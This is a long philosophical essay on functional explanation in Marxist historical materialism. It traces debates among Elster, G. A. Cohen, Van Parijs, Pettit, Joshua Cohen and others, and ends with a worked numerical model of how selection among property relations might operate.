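This reply succeeds as a point of logic, and Elster came to accept most of it. In 1986 he wrote that Cohen's proposal is "hard to fault" in principle, and that both problems also arise for causal laws. He had previously thought that causal and functional explanations still differed in one way. If someone doubts a causal explanation, we can find the steps between cause and effect, which leaves less room for a hidden cause. He had assumed that a functional explanation could be improved only by replacing it with a causal account of the whole loop.

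He gave this up because of an example about social mobility. Suppose talented people from an exploited class can rise into the ruling class. The regime gains their abilities and prospers. Its prosperity creates openings and makes the regime look legitimate, so that people want to rise within it rather than overthrow it. More of them then rise. A researcher might at first know only that mobility occurs wherever it would make a regime prosper. If she then discovered that prosperity brings legitimacy and openings, and that mobility occurs wherever it would have these further effects, she would have a better functional explanation, although she still wouldn't know how legitimacy leads to mobility. Adding that last link would give her a complete causal explanation, so Elster still calls functional explanation second-best.

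However, tracing further consequences helps only if they lead back to the thing we want to explain. In Veyne's case, a historian could keep tracing the benefits to the rulers, such as smaller garrisons and larger villas, without learning what made the poor accept their lot. To address the suspicion of a common cause, he has to examine the steps between the benefit and the behaviour.

Cohen's reply helps Marx's theory much less than it helps consequence laws in general. More cases or a shorter gap would remedy both troubles. Wright could count two transitions, but Elster thinks that the rise of capitalism is the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. He also asks how anyone could tell when capitalist relations first became the best ones for developing the productive forces, or when they will stop being the best. A law that refers only to "beneficial" relations is too vague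 to test, but one that refers to the best relations may be impossible to apply. Elster concludes that looking for the mechanism is a much better use of a researcher's time than looking for more confirming instances. This is practical advice, not a refutation, but it is hard to see what else a researcher with only one instance could do.

### Profitable firms and moving targets

Elster does accept the kind of functional explanation that Cohen called Darwinian, in which competition removes unprofitable firms whatever their owners intend. Suppose some mill owners keep spare parts, perhaps because they like full shelves, while others do not. The mills with spare parts lose fewer days to breakdowns. Their owners make more money and use it to open more mills, which they run in the same way, and the other owners gradually go bankrupt. Twenty years later, nearly every mill keeps spare parts.

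This example meets all five conditions. The habit raises profits, which benefits the firms that have it. Nobody adopted it for that reason, and nobody has noticed the connection. The extra profit pays for the habit to spread.

Even selection among firms works only if firms differ from one another and stick to their habits, and if bankruptcy removes the losers before conditions change. Elster doubts that this last condition usually holds in society. The environment changes quickly compared with the institutions adapting to it, so they seldom come close to the arrangement that would suit it best. Unplanned adaptation responds only to present conditions and cannot anticipate future ones. For example, an industry could spend decades settling on the best layout for a steam-powered mill just as electric motors make that layout obsolete. Elster cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter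 for a vigorous rebuttal of the view that selection among firms works much like selection among organisms.

The comparison is even weaker outside the market. A parliament that passes a bad factory law does not normally cease to exist, and no rival parliament in the same country competes with it. So we can't assume that a law that survives has passed a test like the one that profitable mills have passed. This is the main reason Elster thinks the case he accepts rarely generalises.

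Elster had described a further weakness of blind adaptation in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Natural selection favours a change only if it is an improvement when it appears, so it can't pass through a temporary loss to reach a larger gain. It is like someone walking through fog who always goes uphill and ends on the nearest hilltop, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. People can accept a temporary loss, as when a farmer goes hungry in winter to save seed for the spring, or a manufacturer closes a mill for three months to install better machines.

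A firm can sometimes get through a temporary loss and become more profitable by luck. A rich owner might close his mill on a whim, reopen it with different machines and find that they are better. If his money lasted until then, the later gain explains why his firm did well afterwards, but not why he closed the mill.

The difficulty is serious for a theory of whole economic structures. Changing who controls the land and the workshops is likely to disrupt production before it improves it, since fields go unsown and owners flee with their money. A process that kept only immediate improvements would tend to eliminate the new relations during this disruption. People who foresaw the eventual gain might tolerate the disruption, but then their foresight would be much of the explanation.

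### Choices and games

Elster's alternative to functional explanation reflects his general position, methodological individualism, which is the view that social phenomena should be explained by the actions, beliefs and desires of individuals. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, who wrote *How To Make No Sense of Marx* (1989) against him, quotes Elster's definition, in which social explanation has three tiers. First, causes shape people's desires and beliefs, which then explain what people do. Finally, their actions combine to produce larger results, which may be quite different from what anyone wanted. For example, depositors who hear a rumour each withdraw their savings to be safe, and together they bring down the bank.

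Elster uses game theory for situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others will choose. Its central idea is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is the best reply to all the others. If all the players can see which equilibrium they will reach, they do not have to guess endlessly at one another's guesses.

Elster applies game theory to the modern state, drawing on work by Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein. Organised workers influence how much of the product goes to profit, and capitalists decide how much of the profit to invest. Workers will tolerate profits only if they expect investment to make them better off later. Capitalists will invest only if they expect to keep some of the proceeds. The state, which also has its own aims, can change both sides' expectations by taxing profits and rewarding investment. A policy that favours capital may result from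 this bargaining, so there is no need to assume that capital's needs produced it. Elster admits that the whole game is probably too complex to solve exactly, though simulations and partial models could still be informative.

Elster also uses game theory to criticize Marx's conduct in the German revolution of 1848. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels had announced that the workers would help the bourgeoisie to power and then immediately begin to fight it. A few months later Marx was editing a newspaper that said little about workers' demands and urged the German bourgeoisie to overthrow the old order, which they declined to do. Game theory normally assumes that the players are equally rational and know this about one another. On that assumption, the leading capitalists could see that if they accepted the workers' help, the workers would then turn against them. Elster thinks Marx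 missed this because he was sure that history required a bourgeois revolution first.

Game theory does not always succeed where functional explanation fails. When wages rise, inventors seem to concentrate on machines that save labour. A Marxist may say that they do so because capital needs to hold wages down, but Elster objects that "capital" is only shorthand for many separate capitalists. Game theory would instead explain the pattern by each firm's rational choice, but that choice depends on what the other firms do. If the others don't look for labour-saving machines, wages will keep rising, and it pays to look for them. If the others do look, wages will stop rising and the search is not worth its cost. Elster concludes that firms which all reason this way have no solution they can settle on. He falls back on ordinary causes, such as managers' tendency to focus on whichever cost has just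 gone up. He also grants that game theory takes people's desires as given, and that people are not always rational.

Cohen makes a different objection, that game theory cannot replace functional explanation at the centre of historical materialism. He credits Elster with persuading him that it is highly relevant to some Marxist questions, such as why a class adopts one strategy and not another. In "Forces and relations of production", he allows that it may explain how particular battles between classes go, but argues that to explain which class finally wins, a Marxist has to say which is best able to develop the productive forces at the time. Game theory can therefore help explain many facts about political revolutions, but not why there was a bourgeois revolution at all.

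This is a good account of what a Marxist is committed to, if Cohen has understood Marx correctly, but it gives no independent reason to accept those commitments. Elster can reply that a class doesn't win just by being suited to win, because soldiers, creditors and workers must each choose to take its side. Cohen admits in the same essay that he can't adequately explain what stirs the new class into action or what ensures its victory. But he fairly objects that Elster's example, the game between workers, capitalists and the state, takes private ownership of the means of production as given, when Marx's theory was supposed to explain the origin of that ownership.

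One can accept Elster's demand for a loop without accepting his individualism. Some other analytical Marxists shared that individualism, but Levine, Sober and Wright resist it in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*. They argue that many different combinations of individual actions can produce the same kind of social fact. One mill may be profitable because of its machines, and another because of a strict foreman or a cheap supply of coal. A generalisation about the survival of profitable firms can cover all of these cases, but a list of what each owner did would leave it out. Levine, Sober and Wright still want to know how individuals produce the result in each case.

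Wright makes a similar point in his seminar comments. Market selection is a structural fact about an economy, but it works through the choices of managers, owners, buyers and sellers. It still supports a functional explanation, because a firm can survive because of features that nobody chose for the sake of profit.

Wright also argues that a process can be partly purposeful and partly blind. People may propose changes on purpose, while the actual effects of those changes determine which of them last. Suppose the managers of ten firms each reorganise their factories in the hope of higher profits, and eight of them have misjudged. The two successful arrangements survive and spread as the other firms lose money. The managers' hopes explain why there were ten experiments, but because those hopes were all alike, it is the arrangements' actual effects that explain why these two lasted.

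This makes the step-back argument less damaging. A manager who expects a gain in five years can borrow to cover the losses until then, when the firm will survive or fail in the market by its results. It also suggests that Elster's conditions about intention and recognition are too strict if he applies them to a whole process, since most social change begins with somebody who wants something. They fit better as conditions on how a change survives. If members of parliament keep a factory law because they can see that it is good for industry, their judgement explains why it lasts. But if the law lasts because of an effect on industry that they don't know about, there must be a mechanism that selects among laws as bankruptcy selects among firms.

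## Attempts to keep a weaker functional claim

In *Functionalist Marxism rehabilitated* (1982), a reply to Elster, Philippe Van Parijs based his defence of functional explanation on changes in which something survives and alters its own habits. A parliament, for example, doesn't go bankrupt, but it can repeal a law that is causing trouble and try another. A Mexican journal later published the reply in Spanish as *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado* (1986).

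Van Parijs accepts Elster's demand for a mechanism. G. A. Cohen had thought that suitable evidence could support a functional explanation before anyone knew the mechanism, but Van Parijs replies that such evidence is bound to be missing in subjects without experiments. He claims that a suitable mechanism is common in social life, although Elster had mentioned it only in footnotes.

### Learning without dying

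Natural selection works on whole units. In Elster's kind of example, the habit of keeping spare parts spreads because the mills that have it multiply and the others close. Van Parijs's mechanism, reinforcement, works inside a single unit. Suppose a clerk orders too many spare parts by mistake. The mill loses fewer days to breakdowns that year, the foreman vaguely notices, and the mill keeps ordering the extra parts. The habit lasts because of its effect, without any mill having to fail.

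Reinforcement depends on how satisfied the unit is by its own standards, not on how many descendants it leaves. It can also explain why a particular mill changed, whereas natural selection explains the make-up of a population of mills. However, it requires somebody to notice, at least dimly and occasionally, that the habit produces the benefit. This is hard to reconcile with Elster's condition that the beneficiaries do not recognise the effect. Van Parijs answers that nobody need have introduced the habit for its benefit, and that most people can follow it most of the time without knowing what it does. This is a reasonable answer for a habit whose benefit a few people dimly noticed long ago. But the more clearly people see the benefit, the more their own choices explain the habit.

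Elster doubted that unplanned adaptation could keep up with a changing society. Van Parijs points out that social systems can speed up their own adaptation, because people who are doing badly start looking for alternatives. He adds that even if adaptation usually lags further behind in society than in nature, the difference is one of degree.

Van Parijs also rejects Elster's claim that a long-term benefit can never outweigh a short-term loss unless somebody intends it. A lapwing that pretends to be injured to draw a predator away from its nest risks its own life, but its chicks are more likely to survive. Natural selection can favour this behaviour without any foresight. Van Parijs grants that reinforcement works less well when benefits are delayed, since people must still connect the benefit with its cause when it arrives. This is a serious limitation for a theory of economic structures,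 whose benefits may take generations to appear.

*Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (Schwartz 1993) makes a more general argument for combining mechanisms with functions. It argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms supports functional explanation better than G. A. Cohen's reliance on laws does, contrary to what Elster himself believed. This is plausible, because we can't use a law alone to distinguish the spare parts from the flowers that close at nightfall. With the spare parts, we can trace the path from the benefit back to the habit, so we know that the benefit matters.

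Schwartz also rejects Elster's complaint that functional explanations commit us to strange collective beings, such as a "capital" that has needs and acts on them. He thinks the complaint relies on an implausible individualism that eliminates social phenomena altogether. We can explain why cotton mills keep spare parts without believing in a being called "the cotton industry". But this defence helps only functional explanations that come with a mechanism, and historical materialism still lacks one.

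### From the best to the good enough

The simplest reinforcement story for Marx's theory is that people try out different relations of production, notice which kind best promotes growth, and keep that kind until growth makes another one better. Van Parijs sees that this story requires far too many trials. The relevant effects appear only when the whole society changes, so nobody can learn what serfdom would do to a kingdom by trying it on one farm. In language, by contrast, a speaker can try out a new word one day and drop it the next, and millions of such small trials add up to a change in the language.

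If societies rarely change their relations of production, they will try very few kinds and will probably never find the best. If they change them often, they never settle into relations that fit their productive forces, though the theory says they do. Suppose there are ten possible economic structures and each takes two centuries to show its effects. Trying them all would take two thousand years, by which time the productive forces would have changed and the results of the early trials would be out of date.

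Van Parijs drops the idea that a society searches for the best arrangement. In his revised account, a society stays as it is while conditions are tolerable. When they become intolerable, people start to change things more or less blindly, and they stop when conditions are tolerable again. Elster had mentioned a mathematical model of this kind, the absorbing Markov process, which moves at random from one state to another until it reaches a state that it is very unlikely to leave.

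Suppose, for example, that there are four possible economic structures. One is excellent, two are mediocre and one produces constant crises. In each generation, a society has a one in two chance of abandoning the crisis-ridden structure, but only a one in a hundred chance of abandoning any of the others. When it abandons a structure, it adopts one of the other three at random. In the long run it adopts all four equally often, but it keeps the crisis-ridden structure for an average of two generations and each of the others for an average of a hundred. The society therefore spends 2/302 of its time (less than one per cent) in the crisis-ridden structure and about a third of its time in each of the others.

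This process almost eliminates the worst structure, though nobody compares the alternatives or remembers earlier trials. It requires only that people suffer under a bad structure and can get rid of it. However, it gives the excellent structure no advantage over the mediocre ones. Van Parijs accepts this consequence and describes the process as repulsion from bad structures, whereas the original theory described attraction to the best one.

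Stability alone doesn't make an explanation functional. A stone with one flat side usually comes to rest on that side because the waves can't easily turn it over from there, not because lying that way benefits it. But people leave social arrangements because they are being hurt by them, so the effects of arrangements on people help explain which ones last.

Van Parijs was less sure about social mobility. It can strengthen a regime, as in Elster's example, so rigid societies might give way to mobile ones even if nobody felt any strain. This looks like a functional explanation of mobility, but he wondered whether it is more like explaining a man's obesity by its "function" of preventing the exercise that would make him thinner.

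Many biological adaptations are merely good enough. In the human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, so each eye has a blind spot. An octopus's nerve fibres run behind the retina, so it has no blind spot. Our ancestors never evolved the octopus's arrangement because their own eyes worked and there was probably no path of small improvements from one design to the other.

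But natural selection can also remove traits that work fairly well, since an animal with decent eyes may leave fewer offspring than a neighbour with slightly better ones. Biology therefore supports the claim that a surviving trait did better than the rivals it actually met, while Van Parijs's process supports only the weaker claim that a surviving arrangement was not bad enough to abandon.

Erik Olin Wright, Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober relaxed Cohen's theory in a similar way in *Reconstructing Marxism* (1992). Chibber (2011) explains in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory* that Cohen's version narrows the possible successors of a failing economic structure to the one best suited to further growth. In the weaker version, the successor only has to be compatible with further growth, even if that growth is slower than it could have been. One can also take an intermediate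 position and expect the new relations to be better for production than the rivals actually available.

For example, suppose that serfdom has collapsed in a country where capitalist farms would raise output fastest, peasant cooperatives would raise it more slowly, and separate family farms would raise it very little. If the relations that raise output fastest always prevail, the country will get capitalist farms. If relations need only be compatible with growth, it could get any of the three. The intermediate standard, which selects the best feasible relations, predicts cooperatives if nobody has the money to set up capitalist farms. That prediction still requires some process that favors cooperatives over family farms, such as competition for land. The compatibility standard requires only that people abandon relations under which production cannot grow at all.

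It can be hard to say in advance which economic structures are compatible with growth. The economist Duncan Foley gives an example in his review of the book, *Reconstructing Marxism Review* (1996). In the ancient world, literate slaves did much of the skilled clerical work. They had little reason to keep their masters' records accurately, so masters gave them one by letting them save up to buy their freedom. This solution was harder to adopt in the American South, because whites who owned no slaves hated freed slaves, and the slave-owners needed the political support of these whites. Whether slavery was compatible with skilled work therefore depended partly on whether the owners could modify slavery. The more ways people have of modifying an economic structure, the more structures are compatible with growth, and the less the theory rules out.

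Van Parijs thinks his mechanism also requires a change in what relations of production are supposed to be good for. He cites a 1981 paper in which G. A. Cohen notes a dilemma about fettering. If capitalism becomes a fetter only when growth stops completely, it may never become one. If it becomes a fetter as soon as socialism would grow faster, people may not think the difference worth a revolution. Van Parijs concludes that people look for alternatives because of crises, such as factories standing idle while workers who need their products have no jobs. On this view, the relations that survive are those that avoid severe crises, whether or not they are good for growth. This is easier to believe, but it is far from Marx's theory, since a poor farming society with hardly any growth and few crises could last indefinitely.

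Van Parijs takes another difficulty more seriously. Reinforcement assumes that what is bad for a society is bad for nearly everyone in it. The assumption may hold for smaller reforms such as the Factory Acts, which also served the capitalists' long-term interest. But when one economic structure replaces another, the old ruling class loses for good and so has strong reason to resist. Van Parijs remarks that such a transition has little in common with a majority vote.

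Van Parijs tentatively suggests that beliefs about justice might connect economic failure to political defeat. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an arrangement is legitimate only if no alternative would make its worst-off members better off. If people judge economic structures roughly in this way, a failing structure will come to seem unjust. The exploited will then fight harder, and their rulers may lose the will to use force. But Van Parijs only describes what such an argument would need, and does not show that people have usually judged their societies this way. He concludes that the conditions for a valid Marxist functional explanation are worryingly strict, and that it would be prudent for Marxists to put more work into other approaches, such as game theory.

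### Selection in reserve

Van Parijs still requires a process that has actually operated, but the philosopher Philip Pettit does not. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), he grants that for most social institutions, we know of no process that selected them for their benefits. But he thinks functional explanations can still show why an institution is resilient, meaning it would survive various kinds of disturbance.

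Pettit's example is the golf club. Suppose golf clubs spread simply because people enjoy hitting a ball a long way, but well-off members also make useful business contacts there. If membership fees rose sharply, members would think about leaving, realise they would lose these contacts, and mostly stay. Those who left would soon notice the loss. Pettit calls this virtual selection. The contacts may have played no part in the history of golf clubs, but they explain why the clubs would not easily disappear.

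R. A. Fisher explained why many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. If females become scarce, parents who have more daughters will have more grandchildren, so the numbers even out again. His argument explains why the ratio is stable without describing how any population arrived at it. Pettit thinks G. A. Cohen's consequence laws make good sense if we read them the same way, as claims that certain effects make an institution resilient.

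This mostly changes the question. Elster asked how a benefit could bring an institution about or keep it going, whereas Pettit explains why the institution would survive a crisis that may never happen. Pettit adds that if a benefit would protect an institution against pressure, it has probably done so in the past. But that is a further claim about history, and supporting it would require finding a crisis in which people were about to give up the institution but kept it because of the benefit.

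A version of Elster's demand for a mechanism also applies here, because somebody or something must be ready to restore the institution. Pettit acknowledges this when he discusses the theory that unequal pay and status exist because they attract people to important but unpleasant jobs. If a society made pay and status equal and these jobs went unfilled, everybody might notice the loss, but no individual could bring the old inequalities back. Pettit concludes that the explanation works only if a government, or something like it, would step in. In the golf club, the members recognise the benefit and act on it, so Elster could say that their intentions provide the explanation.

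Virtual selection could still help with part of Marx's theory. If serfdom suited production at a certain level of technique, landowners might have restored it after a plague or a revolt. Once it no longer suited production, it might have lasted a while through habit, but the next serious shock could have ended it. This is a plausible account of fettering, but it explains only how existing relations persist and decline. Capitalism's resilience cannot explain how capitalism began, because there was nothing to restore before it existed. Pettit also notes that if several arrangements are equally beneficial, some other factor must determine which is most resilient, such as how easily each can be morally justified.

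### What the weaker claims leave unexplained

Each of these proposals makes the functional claim easier to defend by having it explain less. Joshua Cohen (not G. A. Cohen) examines what remains of the theory in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*. The minimalist holds that productive power tends to grow, and that no system of property, religion or government will permanently stop that growth. If growth requires a change in the relations of production, that change will occur. The minimalist makes no claim about any other social change.

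The rise of capitalism shows how little this weaker claim may explain. Joshua Cohen draws on two letters about Russia that Marx wrote late in life. At a certain point, farming could not become much more productive without larger units in which people pooled their land, tools and labour. They might have done so by agreement or because a ruler forced them to. In England, on Marx's account, most of the population were peasants who each controlled a small piece of land. The realistic path to larger units was for them to lose their land through force or competition and then work for wages on larger farms. In Russia, peasants held land in common through the village commune, and Marx thought they might move to large-scale farming without first losing it. He wrote that his argument for the inevitability of capitalism applied only to Western Europe.

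If this is right, the level of the productive forces explains why farms had to become larger, but not why England became capitalist. The earlier system of property explains much of that. A minimalist can accept this, because capitalism is one of the arrangements that allow larger farms. But the minimalist could equally accept that Roman law or Protestant beliefs about salvation explain why England became capitalist. Whether a society has capitalist farms or village communes greatly affects how free people are and whether others exploit them, and Marx's theory was supposed to help us understand this.

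Marx may have been wrong about Russia. Eighteen years later, Lenin described the peasants of the communes as capitalism's "deepest and most durable foundation" there. Russia could also import Western machinery, so its problem was not quite the same as England's. Joshua Cohen doesn't endorse every detail of Marx's account, and he admits that the account would need an explanation of why English peasants could not have pooled their land voluntarily. His argument needs only the claim that earlier property relations helped determine which path a country took. That claim is hard to deny, and it is enough to show that the productive forces alone did not select capitalism.

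Joshua Cohen finds a similar vagueness in the idea of fettering. G. A. Cohen later suggested that output might have to include people's standard of living, so that relations fetter the forces when some alternative would provide a better way of life. But we then need to know whose life counts. If fettering depends on the total benefit, relations could count as fetters because changing them would make landowners much richer, even though it would make labourers slightly poorer. If a society avoids fettering whenever nobody could gain without somebody else losing, then a great many societies avoid it, and we can't use the theory to predict which of them will arise. Van Parijs's account of crises has the same problem, because a famine that harms tenants can benefit a landlord who has grain to sell.

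A general explanation can be useful even if it doesn't account for differences between cases. *Reconstructing Marxism*, as Foley reports, gives the example of social insurance. The spread of urban wage labour left workers exposed to unemployment, injury and old age without help from a large family. This explains well why industrial capitalist countries in general developed insurance schemes, but to explain why one country introduced them before another, we have to look at its bureaucracy and constitution. Weak historical materialism could be useful in the same way if it ruled out enough possibilities. Foley thinks it doesn't, and calls it "sustainable but almost contentless".

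Chibber also concludes that if only one economic structure can replace a failing one, the needs of production explain the outcome, and class struggle is merely how it comes about. But if several could replace it, class struggle determines which one does. A weaker functional claim therefore leaves more to be explained by class struggle, which G. A. Cohen had treated as secondary.

*Two Qualms about Functionalist Marxism* (*Philosophy of Science*, 1990) questions whether the functional form helps at all. It argues first that explanations cannot have the structure G. A. Cohen describes, and second that even if they could, they would not clarify the causal core of Marx's theory, for which it recommends an approach by the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman. The first objection is hard to accept as a general rule, because where competition selects firms for their low costs, a law of Cohen's form can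 be true and can summarise what competition does.

The second objection is more damaging, especially to the weaker theories. Suppose a historian knows how English peasants lost their land, who bought it, and why the buyers hired labourers. The fact that capitalism promoted growth adds nothing to her explanation of why it arose, unless she also has reason to think that capitalism would not have spread, or would not have lasted, without promoting growth.

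## What a mechanism would have to do to meet the objection

A historian cannot judge whether capitalism would have spread without promoting growth until she knows what kind of process could have made growth matter. Critics of functional explanation who ask for a mechanism may be asking that some process connect an arrangement's benefits to its existence, that we have evidence of such a process, or that we can describe it in detail. When food keeps disappearing from a locked kitchen, something must be taking it. Droppings behind the stove are evidence of mice, but finding the hole they come through takes more work.

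### Existence, evidence and detail

G. A. Cohen accepts that a mechanism must exist and that we need evidence of one. But he thinks a well-tested consequence law is enough evidence, and he treats a detailed description of the mechanism as optional. He describes this as the difference between explaining why and explaining how, in a passage quoted by Eva Williams, a member of Erik Olin Wright's 2004 seminar.

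In 1983 Elster set a stricter requirement, in a passage that Ylikoski (2001) quotes and criticises in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*. He held that a functional explanation can succeed only if there are reasons to believe in a feedback loop, and that social scientists can provide such reasons only by showing the specific loop in each case. He exempted biologists from showing the loop because the theory of natural selection assures them that some mechanism exists even when they can't find it. After his concession to Cohen in 1986, the demand that social scientists show the specific loop became advice about where to look.

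Ylikoski thinks this is a double standard. Not every biological trait exists because it is useful, so a general belief in natural selection doesn't show that a particular trait does. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, not because redness helped anyone survive. Elster also accepts ordinary causal explanations without a mechanism, although a supposed cause can be just as spurious as a supposed function.

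Ylikoski is right about individual traits, but biologists have an advantage because they know that animals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some animals leave more offspring than others. Nobody has comparable general knowledge about economic structures, so it is fair to ask more of Marx's theory. But the most urgent need is for evidence that some such process operates on property relations at all, and a full account of every transition can wait.

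A complete description of a mechanism is impossible. Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, points out that if every causal claim needed an intermediate step, the claims linking that step to the cause and to the effect would each need one too, and so on without end. We also learn about intermediate steps largely from correlations and experiments, the same kind of evidence that the mechanism was supposed to improve on.

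An example that Ylikoski borrows from the political scientists Morris Fiorina and Russell Hardin suggests how much detail a mechanism needs. Members of the American Congress win votes by helping constituents deal with government agencies. This takes time away from legislation, so they leave more decisions to the agencies. As the agencies grow, more constituents need help, and the members who provide it keep their seats. A researcher can check each link separately, for instance by testing whether members who do more of this work win more votes. Elections select among members roughly as bankruptcy selects among firms. Because the loop works whether or not the members notice it, Ylikoski drops Elster's condition that the beneficiaries must not recognise the effect.

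The detail has to concern how an effect makes its cause persist or spread. One of Wright's students mentioned a finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school, and worried that social class might explain both. Wright replied that even if breakfast did improve school results, that would not be a functional explanation, which would require doing well at school to make children go on eating breakfast. Similarly, economic historians could prove that capitalist farms raised output and still have no evidence that this is why such farms spread.

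Kincaid denies that mechanisms are always essential, but he thinks evidence about a mechanism matters most when a hypothesis assumes a great deal about it, the hypothesis has little other support, and we can check the assumption. Such evidence counts for little if the hypothesis is already well supported and we know hardly anything about the mechanism. Marx's theory is close to the first case, because it assumes that something sorts property relations by their effect on production, and there are very few independent transitions to test it on.

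Knowing an intermediate step also makes it harder to explain a correlation by a hidden common cause. Suppose that productive forms of land tenure generate more tax, and that rulers protect the forms that do. A sceptic may suspect that good soil makes farms productive and their tenure secure, but must then also explain why rulers intervened most often where tax receipts had risen.

But a researcher who uses the same knowledge carelessly can reach the wrong conclusion. If she compares only districts with equal tax receipts, she will find that productive tenures last no longer than others, because she has removed the difference in receipts that protects them. Kincaid warns that social scientists often make this mistake when they add every available variable to a statistical analysis.

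### Four requirements

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz builds a generalised theory of evolution from three elements: reproduction, variation and selection. He argues that evolutionary scientists regard an abstract appeal to evolution as inadequate unless someone can give at least a plausible mechanism for how complex variations arise and how selection acts on them. This seems a reasonable standard for history as well. If we add that the process must be fast enough, an unplanned mechanism for the primacy thesis has to meet four requirements:

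1. Alternative property relations arise.
2. Their effects on productive power change their chances of lasting or spreading.
3. The relations that last or spread pass to later generations in much the same form.
4. The process works faster than unrelated causes change the relations.

These requirements apply whether failing societies disappear or surviving ones change their habits. People who knew which relations would raise output, and had the power to introduce them, could do so without trial and error, but their knowledge and power would then provide most of the explanation.

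If every lord in a kingdom controls land and peasants on the same terms, no process can favour one form of control over another. The terms have to differ, as when one estate rents its fields for cash and its neighbour relies on forced labour, or when a village tries both within a century. Two estates that grow different crops with the same kind of serfs don't count as alternatives, because the land and labour are controlled in the same way on both.

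The arrangements people try need not include the best one imaginable, and Ylikoski sees no reason to ask more of social scientists here than of biologists. But selection requires that some rival arrangement existed. If leases and manorial court records showed a single form of control throughout a region until a decree replaced it everywhere at once, selection among property relations within that region could not explain the change.

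The requirement about productive power is the hardest to meet, because many feedback loops don't involve production. In an example of Cohen's that Ylikoski quotes, an air force's suicide missions inspire reckless young men to enlist, and the new recruits fly more missions. The practice keeps itself going although nobody benefits from it. Serfdom could last in a similar way if lords spent their serfs' dues on soldiers who kept the serfs from leaving. This feedback loop would work just as well if serfdom held production back.

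For Marx's theory, a researcher has to show that relations of production would have been less likely to last or spread if they had done less for production. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science (2022)* argues that functional explanations are especially difficult to test because they are connected to second-order causal claims, which are claims about what a causal relation itself brings about. For example, an ordinary causal claim is that cash rents raise output, and the second-order claim is that they spread because they raise output.

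Suppose cash rents raise output on heavy soil, where tenants must invest in drains, but not on light soil. If cash rents spread equally fast on both, then higher output is probably not what spreads them. If they spread faster on heavy soil, that supports the functional explanation, but the heavy soil might also lie closer to towns, where landlords need cash. Evidence that tenants with drained fields harvested more, and used the money to outbid others for vacant land, would make it much more credible. The paper adds that such a mechanism need not be described in terms of individuals. A record of which farms expanded could be enough, even if nobody knew what each farmer was thinking.

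Historians can be misled if they compare only societies that left good records. Suppose a society leaves good records if it was rich or lasted a long time. The poor societies with good records will then tend to be those that lasted, so poverty will appear to help societies survive even if it has no such effect. Kincaid describes this general error, in which selecting cases by a shared effect of two things creates a correlation between them.

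Passing on property relations is less straightforward than passing on a gene. Children inherit land, lords inherit claims on labour, and courts follow earlier judgments, so a society can keep its relations for centuries after everyone who introduced them has died. But the feature that raised output must also survive. Cohen defines these relations by effective power, and a country might keep a law that protects tenants while landlords gradually regain the power to evict them. Tenants would then lose the security that had encouraged them to improve their fields. If account books and court cases showed such reversals every generation or two under unchanged laws, the process would have no stable relations to accumulate.

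Plagues, wars, disputed successions and changes of religion can all alter who controls the land, whatever the effect on output. New techniques can also change which relations are productive, as Elster pointed out for institutions in general. To find out whether selection could keep up with these changes, a researcher would need to estimate how often they occur and how large an advantage productive relations have.

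### An invented example

If one tenth of a large number of societies have property relations that promote growth, the odds that a society chosen at random has such relations are 1 to 9. If these relations last and spread a little better than the others, so that the odds rise by 5 per cent each generation, the share of societies with them grows from 10 to about 10.4 per cent after one generation.

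To reach nine tenths, the odds have to become 9 to 1, which is 81 times what they were. The number of generations, n, must satisfy:

1.05ⁿ = 81, so n = ln 81 / ln 1.05 ≈ 90

At 25 years per generation, this takes about 2,250 years. After the first five centuries, the share is only 23 per cent. With a 50 per cent advantage, the process takes about 11 generations, or 275 years.

Now suppose that in every generation, 5 per cent of the societies with growth-promoting relations lose them for reasons unrelated to growth. The advantage multiplies the odds by 1.05, and the losses multiply the number of these societies by 0.95. Since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, the relations slowly become rarer. They decline slightly faster than this product implies, because societies that lose them join the other group. After 90 generations, just under 6 per cent of societies have them, compared with 90 per cent without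 the losses.

Even with the 50 per cent advantage, the share of societies with the relations no longer reaches nine tenths. It rises quickly at first, but as the relations spread, more societies can lose them, and the share levels off at 85 per cent. If *s* is the advantage and *m* is the proportion of societies with the relations that lose them each generation, the share of societies without the relations settles at *m*(1 + *s*)/*s*. When *s* and *m* are both 0.05, this comes to 1.05. A share can't be greater than 1, so no society keeps the relations in the long run.

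These hypothetical figures show that a real advantage can be too small to matter. Proving that productive relations last longer on average isn't enough, because the result also depends on how often societies lose them for other reasons.

The advantage doesn't have to be steady. If a severe famine doubled the odds in favour of productive relations once every 14 generations, the long-run effect would be about the same as a 5 per cent advantage in every generation. A historian who found no advantage in quiet centuries should therefore look at how well different property relations survived the worst crises.

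The example also assumes that there are very many societies. If there were only twenty, two of them growth-promoting, a 5 per cent advantage would add less than a tenth of a society in the first generation. One lost war or childless king could easily have a larger effect. The process would be more reliable among estates or villages, which are more numerous, but as Van Parijs argued, some effects of an economic structure appear only when the whole society changes.

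### Calvin and the burghers of Geneva

Religious doctrines can change much faster than property relations. Wright reports Cohen's suggestion that the themes of John Calvin, the Protestant reformer who preached in sixteenth-century Geneva, may have developed according to how the city's burghers received his sermons. The case concerns the superstructure, so it can't confirm the claim that productive forces explain property relations, but it is small enough for someone to trace the whole loop from Calvin's sermons to the burghers' response and back to his themes.

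Calvin preaches on many themes, including thrift and the duty to work hard in one's occupation. The burghers, many of them merchants and craftsmen, respond more warmly to the themes that suit their way of life, so he says more about these and less about the others. His doctrine gradually comes to suit a commercial city through the kind of reinforcement Van Parijs described, although Calvin never intended this.

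The case appears to meet all four requirements. A preacher has many themes to choose from, his audience reacts within days, and he can try again the same week. Books and trained ministers then pass on what he has developed.

However, the burghers might welcome a theme because it flattered them rather than because it helped trade. The loop would then explain why Calvinism pleased merchants, but not by its effect on the economy. To support Cohen's broader theory, the burghers' welcome would have to depend on what the theme did for their economic life, perhaps by making apprentices more reliable or partners more willing to trust each other.

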